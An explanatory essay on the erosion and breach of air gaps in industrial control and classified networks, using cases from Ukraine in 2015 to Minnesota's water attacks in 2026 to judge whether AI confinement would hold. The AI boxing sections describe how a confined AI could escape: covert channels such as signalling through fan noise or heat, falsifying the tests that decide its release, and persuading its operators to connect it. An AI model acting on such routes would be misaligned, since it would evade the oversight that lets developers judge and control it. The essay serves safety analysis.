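# How air gaps eroded in industrial and classified computing, and what that suggests about isolating AI

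## What an air gap is and why it is compared with confining AI

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from all others. Armed forces use air gaps to protect secrets, and the operators of power stations, factories and waterworks long relied on them to keep outsiders from reaching the machinery. Many of those operators have since connected their systems to the outside, one link at a time, and intruders have reached some of the systems that stayed disconnected. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have proposed isolating it in much the same way, at least until they know how it behaves. The industrial record helps in judging whether AI developers would maintain that isolation, because organisations with strong reasons to isolate their systems did not keep them isolated.

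### The definition, and what falls short of it

The security glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States agency for technical standards, defines an air gap as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical connection, so data crosses only when a person moves it. Synac's online glossary entry *air gap* uses the same wording and gives the example of two computers on opposite sides of a room, with someone carrying a disk from one to the other to transfer data.

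The wording doesn't mention radio. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) is a reply to a colleague on an industry mailing list who had suggested adding "or wirelessly" to the first condition. The addition is sensible, though a working Wi-Fi link would normally fail the second condition anyway, because it moves data without anyone's help.

The definition also allows an isolated machine to receive new files every day, as long as someone brings them on removable media, such as a USB drive or a disc. The air gap remains intact even if one of those files carries a virus. The industry uses the term even more loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping* includes "logical air gaps", which separate systems on the same network by means such as encryption and access rules. These don't meet the official definition, so a company's claim that a system is "air-gapped" needs checking before it counts as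 evidence.

Several weaker arrangements do part of the same job:

| Arrangement | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | A device on the link between two networks passes or blocks traffic according to rules | The link is still there, and one mistaken rule opens it |
| Segmented network | The owner divides one network into zones and limits the traffic between them | An intruder in one zone has a possible route to the next |
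| Guard | A system between a classified and an unclassified network inspects each message and passes only what meets its rules | Harmful content that satisfies the rules gets through |
| Data diode | Hardware lets data flow in one direction only | Anything harmful that travels in the permitted direction arrives |
| Sandbox | Software confines the program running in it, usually on shared hardware that still has network connections | A flaw in the confining software lets the program out |

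Engineers began building guards in the late 1970s, and one early model exported email from a classified system only after a human had reviewed it. Later models check addresses, security labels, attachments and digital signatures automatically. The owners of classified networks wanted data to pass between systems, and automated checks took over work that a reviewer had done by hand.

In industry, the separation that matters is usually between two networks inside one company. The control network runs the physical equipment. At a waterworks, for example, its computers read the level in a tank and start the pumps. The business network handles office work such as email and invoices, and is usually connected to the internet. A controls engineer writing in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM described what happens after somebody unplugs the cable between them. The control network still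 needs files from outside, such as corrected control logic from a consultant, an Adobe update for the program staff use to read manuals, or a better recipe from the laboratory. Staff then carry the files in on a USB drive or a laptop, or they install a modem, and each of these can bring in malware.

The engineer concluded that true air gaps do not exist in industrial control, with possible exceptions such as nuclear reactors. That conclusion rests partly on a strict definition of an air gap as complete isolation from the outside world. A plant that takes in everything by USB drive still has an air gap by the official definition, even if it provides little protection. The column also includes evidence that does not depend on the definition. In it, Sean McGurk, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity operations centre, says that in hundreds of assessments at private companies,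 his teams never found the control network separate from the business network. They found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

### Erosion and breach

McGurk's connections and the infected USB drive are different kinds of failure. The first is erosion, in which the owners of an isolated system add connections to it over time, by decision or by neglect. For example, a small firm keeps its payroll computer off the internet until the tax software needs an update. The bookkeeper plugs in a network cable and leaves it there because another update will come next month. The second is a breach, in which something crosses the boundary of a system that its owners still believe to be isolated. This would happen if nobody ever plugged in a cable, but the bookkeeper brought a spreadsheet from home on a drive that carried a virus. The best-known example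 is Stuxnet, malware that reached an isolated uranium enrichment plant in Iran.

An air gap erodes when its owners open it on purpose, which is evidence about what they want from their systems, whereas a breach is evidence about how strong the barrier was. A stronger barrier won't stop owners from opening it, but a rule against new cables might. That rule wouldn't stop a breach that comes in through a spreadsheet.

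In practice, erosion can lead to a breach, as when the firm forgets about its cable and an intruder gets in through it. This is likely to happen at a residual connection, a link left in place on an otherwise isolated system because some work depends on it, such as updates, logging or authentication. Owners can also decide to re-isolate a system, which means removing connections it had gained.

### Keeping something out and keeping something in

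Most air gaps exist to keep attackers out or to stop secrets from leaking to them, whereas confining an AI means keeping something in. An outside attacker may try the barrier and leave, but a confined AI can test it constantly. The AI's operators also have to open the barrier regularly to give it inputs.

Confining an AI is harder than keeping out an attacker in some ways and easier in others. An outside attacker has to find an isolated system, cross the boundary and, if the aim is to steal something, bring the data back. A capable program confined inside the system starts at the boundary and can probe it whenever it runs. Its operators also exchange messages with it, because they built it for that purpose. But they can pause, copy, examine or delete the program, whereas a plant manager has no such control over a foreign intelligence service.

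A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. A ministry with secrets uses one to let reports in and nothing out. A power plant uses one to send temperature readings to head office without letting any commands back in. Neither arrangement suits an AI that people want to question, because questions have to go in and answers have to come out.

Boxing is the usual name for confining an AI system so that it can affect the world only through channels its operators choose. A box does not require an air gap, since a developer can build the box from a sandbox on a networked machine. For current systems, isolation depends largely on whether there is live internet access, meaning that the model or its tools can reach real outside websites rather than stored copies. Such access was involved in the isolation failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

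### What the early texts on boxing claimed

People proposed confining AI long before there was any system that might need it. In 1986 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested confining machines more capable than humans so that people could study and use their output safely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later proposed an "oracle", an AI that would only answer questions.

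In 2010, another philosopher, David Chalmers, asked whether the "singularity", a supposed chain of events in which AI systems design ever more capable successors, could be made leakproof. Developers would create the systems inside a simulated world, watch them there, and let nothing out until the systems had shown themselves to be benign. Chalmers then criticized this ideal step by step.

- An AI that has no effect on anybody is useless, and merely observing it already lets information out.
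- Its creators will presumably have some way of giving it more access, to the internet for instance, and many of the benefits may lie in doing so.
- An AI that can talk to them can describe the diseases it would cure and the people who will die while they hesitate.
- Forbidding conversation is not enough if the system has human texts from which to learn human psychology, so the designers must also stop information from leaking in.

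He concluded that if a system far beyond human intelligence "wants to escape, it almost certainly will". He still recommended virtual worlds for earlier and weaker systems, as almost certainly safer than giving them bodies. Developers of today's language models break his condition about incoming information from the outset by training the models on human writing.

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, tried to turn Chalmers's ideal into a defined problem in computer security and proposed a protocol for stronger confinement. He claimed only that it "might delay" harm from the system while people benefit from it. A later presentation of the work, IAI's *The AI containment problem*, calls secure long-term confinement unlikely and expresses the hope that the protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

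One obstacle is the covert channel, a route that nobody designed for communication. For example, an AI that controls the fan cooling its processor could use it to send Morse code. In 2014, researchers showed that malware on an isolated computer could send data to a nearby mobile phone using only the radio signals the computer itself emits. A year later, they used heat to pass data between computers. Both demonstrations began with hostile software already on the isolated machine. Getting it there is the hard part for an outside attacker, but a hostile AI confined to the machine would be there from the start.

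In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reviewed possible controls on an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and called the exercise "generally discouraging". They held that developers should always use physical isolation, but that it would not be enough to make an oracle safe. They thought an oracle would be easier to make safe than an AI free to act, partly because confinement makes other controls work better.

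These arguments concern what a very capable system could do to its confinement, and none of them needs an example from industry. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued from computability theory, the study of which questions an algorithm can settle. Evidence that air gaps had held or failed could neither support nor refute a proof of that kind.

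### From air gaps to AI

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy considered a human-level AI being tested in a laboratory and asked, "Why not just use airgapping?" They answered that the laboratory can cut the internet connection, but this "does nothing to protect the integrity of tests being performed". Nor does it protect the monitoring or stop the AI from modifying the hardware it runs on. The integrity of the tests matters because developers use them to decide whether to let a system out. An AI that falsified its results would not need to cross the air gap, because the developers would connect it themselves.

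Babcock and colleagues also had doubts about sandboxes. They searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years. They worried about users as well. If a container doesn't work with researchers' usual tools, or is too tedious to configure, a researcher will at some point disable a security feature to get the work done. The plant engineer with the USB drive was in the same position. Babcock and colleagues regarded containment as a tool for testing and developing AI, and agreed with the sceptics that it is not a long-term solution.

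*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) came close to the distinction between erosion and breach. It separated an AI that escapes from one that its owners release, and gave four motives for release: profit or competition, moral qualms about confinement, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation, such as when losing a war. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) added criminal and terrorist motives. Competition is the motive most relevant to air gaps. A firm whose rivals let AI run their operations will lose to them unless it does the same. Sotala doubted that accidents would deter every company, since firms kept trusting trading algorithms with enormous sums even after a software fault cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. He also pointed out that one group's careful confinement of its AI is of limited use if another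 group releases its own, and that a confined AI can still be in charge if the people outside habitually do whatever it recommends.

Sotala's precedents were business automation, trading and weapons. The history of air gaps is in one respect a closer precedent, because it includes owners who started from isolation and had good reasons to keep it. The argument from that history to AI has four premises:

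1. Connection is useful. An organisation gets more out of a system that exchanges data with others.
2. Usefulness wears down isolation. Given time, owners add connections.
3. What stays isolated can still be breached.
4. AI will be no different. Its developers will feel the same pull towards connection, and their barriers will have the same sorts of holes.

If all four hold, nobody should count on isolation to keep advanced AI cut off for long.

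Few people dispute the first premise in general, though the amount of use varies. The engineer in Communications of the ACM said his home heat pump's thermostat probably has a true air gap. The premise looks especially strong for AI, because Chalmers expected much of the benefit to come from access.

The argument depends heavily on its second premise, a generalisation about how owners behave. McGurk's figures strongly support it for the private companies that his teams assessed, but they do not cover organisations that those teams never visited. The published record probably leans towards failure, because an air gap that holds for thirty years makes no news. The nuclear exception also matters, because if reactor operators really have kept their control systems isolated, then usefulness wears down isolation only under some conditions, and we would need to know which.

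The third premise is only about what can happen, so a single good case proves it. It is therefore the safest of the four premises, but also the least informative, because it leaves out how much effort a breach takes. For anyone who, like Yampolskiy, wants confinement mainly to gain time, it matters greatly whether a typical breach takes an afternoon or several years of work by a government.

The fourth premise is an analogy, and isolating an AI could prove easier or harder than isolating a control network. It could be easier because a control network may stay in service for decades, which gives its air gap plenty of time to erode, while the box that Babcock and colleagues had in mind has to last only as long as the testing does. It could be harder because a pump controller cannot persuade its operators to connect it, whereas the AI that Chalmers described would have both the means and the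 opportunity to do so. Commercial pressure probably also makes isolation harder for the AI developer, since a water company can sell water without an internet connection, but a firm that sells access to an AI has to connect its customers to it somehow.

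## How power companies and factories connected their control networks

A control network is built around the equipment it runs. In a boiler house of the 1980s, for example, a sensor sent steam pressure readings by wire to a controller, a small, sturdy computer in a cabinet nearby. The controller compared each reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and adjusted the fuel valve. Operators watched the plant on screens in a control room, where they changed setpoints and dealt with alarms. To change how the controller behaved, an engineer rewrote its logic on another computer and loaded it over the plant's own wires.

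None of this needed an outside connection. The equipment had little built-in protection, because its makers had designed it for speed and reliability. A typical controller carried out any correctly formatted command without checking who had sent it, which was tolerable as long as only people admitted to the site could send one. Many plants were isolated because there was nothing useful to connect to, not because anyone had chosen isolation as a security measure. When useful connections became available, managers probably didn't think that making them meant giving up a defence.

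### The links and the reasons for them

At many factories, the first lasting link served business software. In the mid-1990s, manufacturers were installing systems such as SAP to plan purchases, stock and orders, and these systems worked better with live figures from the plant. *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011), written by an employee of Waterfall Security, a company that sells data diodes, reports that managers wanted to know how much raw material was left, how much product was ready, how good it was and how heavily the machines were running. According to the paper, the link generally cut a large site's costs by 3–8%. Without it, most control systems would keep running safely, but few of the sites could still make money.

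The data only had to travel outwards, but an ordinary network link carries traffic both ways, so malware that arrived in an office email now had a possible route to the controllers.

Such a link can be easy to overlook. A reader commenting on Eric Byres's blog post *SCADA Security* described an old control system that he had taken for a good example of an air gap. Its two Windows NT computers were networked only with the plant equipment. Their USB ports didn't work, because Windows NT had no drivers for them, and staff made backups only on new blank CDs. Then he remembered a serial cable that carried operating data from the controllers to the site's records. For convenience, the plant's owner had run that link through a device on the corporate network. He concluded that the PCs might have had a reasonable air gap but the controllers had none.

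Remote support came from the companies that sold the equipment, and maintenance managers were glad of it. A specialist who could dial in to a faulty system saved the plant an air fare and perhaps a day of lost production. In exchange, the plant's security came to depend partly on the vendor's passwords and laptops. In 2020 the pandemic added many more such links. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff and surveys the industry, found five years later that many of the hurried arrangements had never given way to properly structured ones. Plants would also find it hard to do without their vendors. In a 2026 SANS survey covered in Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), 58% of respondents said they would be down within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared, and only 10% could carry on indefinitely. (OT, or operational technology, is the industry's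 term for control equipment.)

Control systems began to need regular software updates once vendors moved their operator screens from special-purpose machines to ordinary PCs. The PCs were cheaper, but they had the security flaws of office computers and needed the same patches and antivirus updates. Security staff often asked for the connection themselves, because an update server saved them from carrying files to every machine and shortened the time that known flaws stayed open. The server also regularly brought in files from outside that the plant's computers were set up to trust.

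Electricity and water companies had a further reason to connect, because their equipment is spread over whole regions. They had long run distant substations and pumping stations from central control rooms over private telephone lines and radio, so central control often came before links to their business networks. Many later moved this traffic to standard networking equipment and to networks they shared with other users. Operations managers wanted fewer people at each site and a quicker response to faults. But an intruder who took over one operator's workstation could send commands to every site it controlled.

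The newest link runs to the cloud, meaning computers that another company operates and rents out over the internet. Vendors and production managers wanted it because software that compares readings from many machines can predict breakdowns and save energy. This analysis only requires data to leave the plant, but some customers also let data or commands come back in. According to a SANS survey reported in Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 37% of organisations are using or piloting AI to automate, optimise or control industrial processes. Of the systems already in operation, 26% can write data or commands back to the control system, mostly through a cloud connection. The owners of another 26% didn't know whether theirs could. An AI supplier, a cloud host and an automation vendor each provide a part, and none of them documents what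 the combined system can do.

### The Purdue model

Many engineers used the Purdue model to arrange these links. Theodore Williams and his colleagues at Purdue University developed it around 1990 to plan how the computers in a factory should work together, from the machines up to the accounts department. Security specialists later used its layers to decide where to put barriers.

| Level | What it contains |
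|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | The business network: orders, email, accounts, head office |
| 3.5 | A buffer zone, which security specialists added later |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site, such as the historian, a database that stores the plant's readings |
| 2 | Operators' screens and the software behind them |
| 1 | Controllers |
| 0 | The physical process, with its sensors, valves, motors and breakers |

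In the security version, each level exchanges data only with its neighbours, and the business network has no direct connection to the plant. All traffic between the two stops in the buffer zone. The historian sends its readings to a replica there, which office staff consult. An update server in the zone collects patches, which engineers test before installing them. A vendor's technician logs in to a machine in the zone, authenticates again, and opens a session from there that plant staff can monitor and cut off.

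The owner gives up the air gap in this design, since data crosses without anyone carrying it, but gets a short list of known links, each with a purpose, a log and a way to shut it off. Vendors came to prefer this arrangement. Byres (2011) pointed out in *#1 ICS and SCADA Security Myth* that Siemens, a controller maker, had advised customers in a security notice to protect or air-gap their networks, but removed the advice within months. He also looked for an air gap in Siemens's diagram of a high-security plant and couldn't find one.

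But managed links need upkeep, which costs money every year. A firewall rule that an engineer opens for a weekend's work will stay open unless somebody remembers to close it. A sensor that reports directly to a cloud service skips most of the levels. Monitoring is also thinnest near the machinery. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS survey of 330 professionals, found that 20% had full visibility of threats at level 3 and only 10% at level 2, where the operators' screens are.

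### What the government's assessors found

Sean McGurk, who then ran the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations centre, told a US House subcommittee on 25 May 2011 that his teams had done hundreds of assessments and found no company that kept its control and business networks separate. On average, the two networks had 11 direct connections between them. The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Cybersecurity* (2011), also gives some details of how the companies came to take part.

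If those companies had been a random sample, the result would be close to conclusive. Even if the "hundreds" were only 200, finding no isolated network among them would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of all companies had one.

But the sample wasn't random. McGurk told the subcommittee that the assessments were "completely voluntary" and that companies had to request help. His teams had done 75 risk assessments in the past year and visited companies ranging from a firm with seven employees to some of the ten largest in the country. Some companies had called after an intrusion. He did not describe the sample behind the "hundreds", including how many were power companies or factories.

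A company that has just had an intruder in its control system is more likely than most to have a link that intruders can use, and a company with an isolated plant has less reason to ask for help. But companies that invite federal assessors may be more careful than average, in which case the others would be less well isolated. The figures also leave out publicly owned utilities, and local governments own most of the large waterworks in the United States. That may partly explain why the Waterfall employee wrote, two months after the hearing, that the water sector still routinely used air gaps.

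McGurk's testimony is therefore good evidence that connection was normal in private industry by 2011, but weaker evidence that no isolated networks remained. The average of 11 links may be more informative, because it suggests that the typical owner had added links repeatedly, probably for different departments.

### Whether cutting the cable helps

Byres, the controls engineer who doubted that true air gaps exist in industry outside nuclear reactors, thought that removing the links could leave a plant worse off. In *The Air Gap*, Byres (2013) argued that the USB drives and laptops that replace a cut cable are harder to manage and just as easy to infect. A contractor's laptop may also leave no record of what it transfers, whereas a firewall can log the traffic that passes through it.

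Byres also argued that an engineer who is sure the plant is isolated will not look for an intruder or prepare for one. In *SCADA Air Gaps*, he explained that he had nothing against data diodes or any other device. He objected to the idea that one can isolate a control system completely and rely on that single defence.

Byres worked for Belden, whose Tofino firewalls protect control networks that stay connected, so his employer stood to gain if customers gave up on air gaps. The best reply also came from a vendor, Waterfall, in an article answering Byres's original 2011 blog post. The article granted that infected updates and dishonest insiders could get past an air gap, but rejected the idea that a plant might as well connect its networks because files have to get in somehow. An air gap stops every attack that has to travel over an outside network, including worms and intruders who control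 their tools remotely. If the business needs live data, a diode can send it out without letting anything back in. Paul Ferguson, a security researcher at Trend Micro, had come to think full separation was impractical for most companies, but he still commented under Byres's post that an air gap "sure does remove a vast amount of the threat".

Byres was right that the routes multiply, but a USB drive is much less useful to an attacker than a network link. Malware may get in just as easily on a drive, but the attacker can't then watch what happens or change the plan. The diode meets only some of the demands for connection. It suits production data and read-only analytics, and staff can carry updates in by hand. Remote support and central control don't work through a diode because both need commands to travel inwards. Attackers in Ukraine used those two kinds of access in December 2015.

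### The attack on Ukraine's electricity distributors

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power supplied by three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine. Months earlier, they had used infected email attachments to get into the companies' business networks. There they collected passwords, including some that staff used to reach the control networks remotely. This remote access did not require two-factor authentication. On the day of the attack, the intruders logged in, took over the operators' software and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also damaged the devices that passed commands from the control rooms to some of the substations, so operators could not close the breakers there remotely.

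An American government team that interviewed staff in Ukraine estimated that about 225,000 customers lost power. The outages lasted between one and six hours. They were that short because the companies could still work without their computers, by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. The control systems took far longer to repair, and the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for weeks.

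The attackers used links that the companies had built for their own staff and gave commands that an operator might have given, so they didn't need a flaw in the breakers or in the software that controlled them. An air gap between the business and control networks would have blocked this route. The attackers might have found another way to get a program onto the control network, but it would have had to run without their direction, as Stuxnet did in Iran.

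The case also suggests that the harm from a connection depends on whether people can still manage without it, and recent evidence on that is not encouraging. Help Net Security reported that only 15% of the 696 practitioners in the 2026 SANS survey said they could safely run their critical processes by hand for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they were partly able to, and 40% didn't know. The security chiefs SANS questioned separately were far more confident. All of them expected their plants to keep running if the office network failed completely, and 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems. But that group was smaller, and few of them had tested the assumption with regular technical exercises.

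### How connected control networks are now

Isolation has become uncommon but has not disappeared. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* that the security company Forescout found only 13% of network segments containing control equipment were fully isolated. Many of the rest also held ordinary office devices. This is consistent with McGurk's figure of zero because a segment is only part of a company's network, and a company may isolate one safety system while connecting everything else.

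Cloud services are more widespread still. Only 17% of respondents to the 2025 SANS survey used none, although the question covered office networks as well as control systems, so the figure does not mean that 83% of plants send data to the cloud. The survey also found that 31% of respondents had no central list, or no list at all, of the points where people could reach their control systems remotely. Owners without such a list would have trouble isolating their plants again, because they would not know which connections to remove. Remote access was also the main source of reported incidents, half of which began with an outsider gaining unauthorised access.

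Shared logins link office and control systems in a way that network diagrams don't show. A firewall between two networks gives little protection if the same stolen password works on both. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that stolen logins shared between office and control systems were one of the two most common kinds of incident in the 2026 survey, tied with ransomware at 31%.

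Plants that have kept full or near-full air gaps report the kind of trouble Byres predicted. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 24% of respondents named infected removable media as a way in, up from 15% a year earlier. A larger share, 44%, named devices that outsiders can reach from the internet, up from 33%, according to Help Net Security. These percentages measure how many respondents named each route, not how many attacks used it, but they don't support the idea that carrying files by hand is as dangerous as being online.

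A survey by the firewall maker Fortinet suggests that separation has improved. The share of respondents whose intrusions had reached both office and control systems fell from 60% in 2025 to 24% in 2026. Computertrends' *Kdy je více zaznamenaných útoků dobrou zprávou?*, a Czech article on the results, attributes the fall to better barriers between the two networks. Better barriers are probably part of the explanation, but companies rarely rebuild that many networks in a year. The share of respondents who gave their security programmes the top rating also dropped, from 49% to 17%, so the respondents or their standards may have changed too. The proportion with control systems less than five years old doubled to 40%, and new systems often have more remote access and more cloud links than the ones they replace.

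## Water systems whose controllers sit directly on the internet

The intruders in Ukraine had to work through business networks for months before they could open a breaker. At some small waterworks, the controller that runs a pump sits directly on the public internet, with no business network in between, so anyone who finds its address can try to connect.

A small town's wells, water towers and sewage pumps are scattered, and putting a cellular modem at each site is cheaper than sending a worker round every day. The modem has an internet address, and the installer sets it to pass incoming traffic to the controller so that an operator can check the pump from home. Strangers can reach the controller too unless the installer sets a password, limits access to known addresses or adds a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for authorised users. Many installers leave the factory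 settings unchanged.

The security company Tenable blames the exposed controllers on tight budgets and a lack of specialist staff. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that Tenable found small utilities connecting controllers directly to the internet or running their plants through TeamViewer and AnyDesk, consumer programs for controlling a computer remotely. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, another vendor's chief executive describes a utility with 900 employees and one IT person, who looks after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. If that example is realistic, a village waterworks probably has no IT staff.

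Some utilities may not know that they have an internet connection. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that operators, vendors and system integrators (contractors who assemble control systems) had installed modems that may be missing from a utility's records. Contractors also tend to reuse network designs. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint notice from the federal police and the environmental regulator, reports that several victims had similar networks supplied by third parties, so a method that worked on one customer could work on the next.

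In 2013, an intruder used a modem to reach the control system of a dam in New York, according to Srinivasan and Karimi (2025) in *Threat-Based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems*. The intruder could read the status of the sluice gate but could not move it, because the gate was offline for maintenance.

### How scans count exposed controllers

Shodan and Censys are search engines for devices. They try to connect to addresses across the internet and store the replies. Each attempt goes to a port, a numbered entry point that a particular kind of software normally uses. A controller's reply often includes its manufacturer and model, and sometimes a serial number, so a researcher can use the stored replies to count devices without contacting them. For example, Duque Anton, Fraunholz and colleagues (2021), in *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems*, found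 one family of Schneider Electric controllers by searching Shodan for port 502 and the words "Schneider Electric BMX".

A port number alone is weak evidence that a device is an industrial controller. For *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, Cheek (2026) searched for the port that most Rockwell Automation controllers use and found 62,060 addresses in the United States. Shodan had a product label for only about 1,950 of them, and the devices on that port included web servers, home routers and a webcam. Cheek works for Flare, a company that sells exposure monitoring, but he is unusually open about the errors in such counts.

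A scan can count one installation several times, because a site with several modems usually gets a block of neighbouring addresses from its mobile carrier. Cheek took 434 American addresses and merged the neighbours, which left 285 groups. The largest had 19 addresses with the same software and open ports, and was almost certainly a single installation. At the same ratio, the 2,945 American addresses with Rockwell equipment that Censys reported on 30 July 2026 would represent about 1,900 installations. The sample wasn't random, though, and neighbouring addresses may sometimes belong to unrelated customers.

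The totals are also too high because they include honeypots, imitation controllers that security researchers put online to watch what attackers do. Cheek found 42 supposed Rockwell controllers with the same serial number, all on rented cloud servers, which are not used to control pumps. Censys labels many honeypots as such but still includes them in its published totals. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) points out that scanners probably mistake some honeypots for real devices and some real devices for honeypots, so automated labels cannot fully solve the problem.

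Other errors make the counts too low. Many controllers are online only part of the time. Cheek found 1,512 in a single collection, after removing decoys, and 2,810 over a month, and he could rule out changing addresses as the cause of the difference. A utility that checks its own addresses once and finds nothing may have checked while a controller was offline. Some of Rockwell's oldest models also use a different port, so the usual searches miss them.

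The published totals depend heavily on what each researcher searched for:

| Date of data | Source | What the count covers | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2011 | Éireann Leverett's master's thesis, University of Cambridge | Industrial devices matching a set of Shodan searches, worldwide | About 7,500 |
| April 2020 | Duque Anton and colleagues | Controllers from five manufacturers in Shodan, worldwide | "More than 13000" |
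| April 2026 | Censys, cited by Cheek | Addresses with Rockwell equipment, United States | 3,891 |
| July 2026 | Censys, cited by Cheek | The same | 2,945 |
| July–August 2026 | Cheek | Rockwell controllers in Shodan, decoys removed, United States | 1,512 |

The figure of 13,000 comes from the study's abstract, but the counts it gives for the five controller families add up to only about 4,800. *Rouxii* (2026), a paper on AI systems that detect decoys, cites a recent census of about 150,000 exposed industrial systems. The census estimated that roughly one in five was a decoy or otherwise abnormal, which would leave around 120,000.

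These figures don't show a sixteenfold rise since 2011, because Leverett searched for a limited set of products in a search engine that was two years old, and the census covers many more kinds of equipment. Even the most similar counts are hard to compare. Duque Anton and colleagues found 1,197 of Rockwell's MicroLogix 1400 controllers in the United States in 2020. Cheek found 998 in 2026, also through Shodan, but his number includes the related MicroLogix 1100 and leaves out decoys. The two counts do show that many controllers of this type were still online in 2026.

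These totals don't show how many waterworks are exposed, because Rockwell sells to many industries and most of the addresses are registered to a mobile carrier, which hides the owner. Cheek could trace only a few addresses to an organisation, but those organisations were disproportionately municipal.

### Oldsmar and the Unitronics attacks

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that someone had taken over his mouse and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Waterworks use small amounts of it to reduce acidity, but it is caustic at high concentrations. The operator immediately changed the setting back, and nobody was harmed. Officials suspected that an intruder had come in through TeamViewer, a remote-access program. According to an advisory from the state of Massachusetts, the plant's computers shared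 one password for remote access and appeared to have no firewall.

There may have been no intruder. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time, called it a non-event and said the employee had probably changed the setting himself by accident. The FBI then said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had caused the event. Oldsmar is therefore weak evidence about attackers. But people could control the plant's operator screens from outside, and its records evidently weren't enough to determine whether anyone had done so.

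The attacks of November 2023 are not in doubt. A group calling itself CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, took over controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. At a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the controller's screen displayed an anti-Israel message. Staff switched to manual operation, and customers kept their water. Another of the attacks left more than 150 homes in the west of Ireland without water for about two days. US agencies eventually counted at least 75 compromised devices, including at least 34 at American water and wastewater utilities. The attackers needed little skill, because the controllers were on the internet and many still had the factory password, 1111.

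### Minnesota, July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit control systems at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. State officials disclosed the attack on 28 July, as ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026) reported. Four cities described the effects, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026):

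- Braham's water plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed.
- Plymouth had trouble with the cellular links to two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, and ran them by hand.
- South St. Paul kept its services going after the attack affected its automated controls.
- Maple Plain also kept its services going, but declared a local emergency to support its response.

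The state's IT agency was still working out how many of the other systems had been disrupted. On 28 July it knew of no request still in effect for residents to change how they used drinking water. SC Media later linked the attack to boil-water notices. CISA mentioned such notices in its national alert but didn't say where they were issued, so they may have been in other states.

The agency called the attack coordinated because the incidents had similar timing, targets and methods of access. It did not identify the attacker or the equipment. Tenable suspected CyberAv3ngers, mainly because the attack resembled the group's earlier ones.

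The federal notices describe the method in more detail, though they do not name Minnesota. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI since 27 July. The attackers connected to MicroLogix controllers over the internet, changed the controllers' addresses and set new passwords, so operators could no longer see or control the equipment. The FBI and EPA described the attackers as "turning on" passwords, which suggests that some controllers had none. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. Loss of pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

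The Minnesota attackers probably also used exposed controllers, but the state's officials hadn't published the technical details. The officials said that their incidents resembled what federal agencies had seen elsewhere, and Plymouth's trouble with cellular links is consistent with that. A scan by the security company Forescout also found 22 exposed Rockwell controllers in the cities under attack, 19 of them on one mobile carrier's network. The Hacker News' *Over 4,400 Rockwell PLCs Exposed Online, 22 Found in Water Attack Cities* (2026) notes that Forescout could not confirm that attackers had compromised any of the 22.

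In August, CISA gave its first national figure, saying it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water and wastewater systems in July. The activity most often came through a controller connected directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

### Whether utilities disconnected

The utilities had plenty of warning. In March 2026, EPA's *U.S. Water Systems Should Strengthen Cybersecurity in Light of Middle East Activity* (2026) told them to limit their controllers' exposure to the internet and replace default passwords. On 20 March, Rockwell Automation (2026) repeated its advice to disconnect controllers. On 7 April, federal agencies issued a joint advisory about attacks linked to Iran, and they updated it on 22 July, four days before the Minnesota attack.

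Some owners may have acted on these warnings. Between 7 April and 30 July, the number of American Rockwell addresses that Censys found fell by 24%. Cheek cautions that one cannot tell from two snapshots whether owners had disconnected their equipment or some links were just down that day. Even if owners had taken every missing address offline, about three-quarters were still online after nearly four months. No comparable count of water controllers exists for the earlier warnings, after Oldsmar and the Unitronics attacks, but the attacks of 2026 show that many utilities had either stayed connected or connected since.

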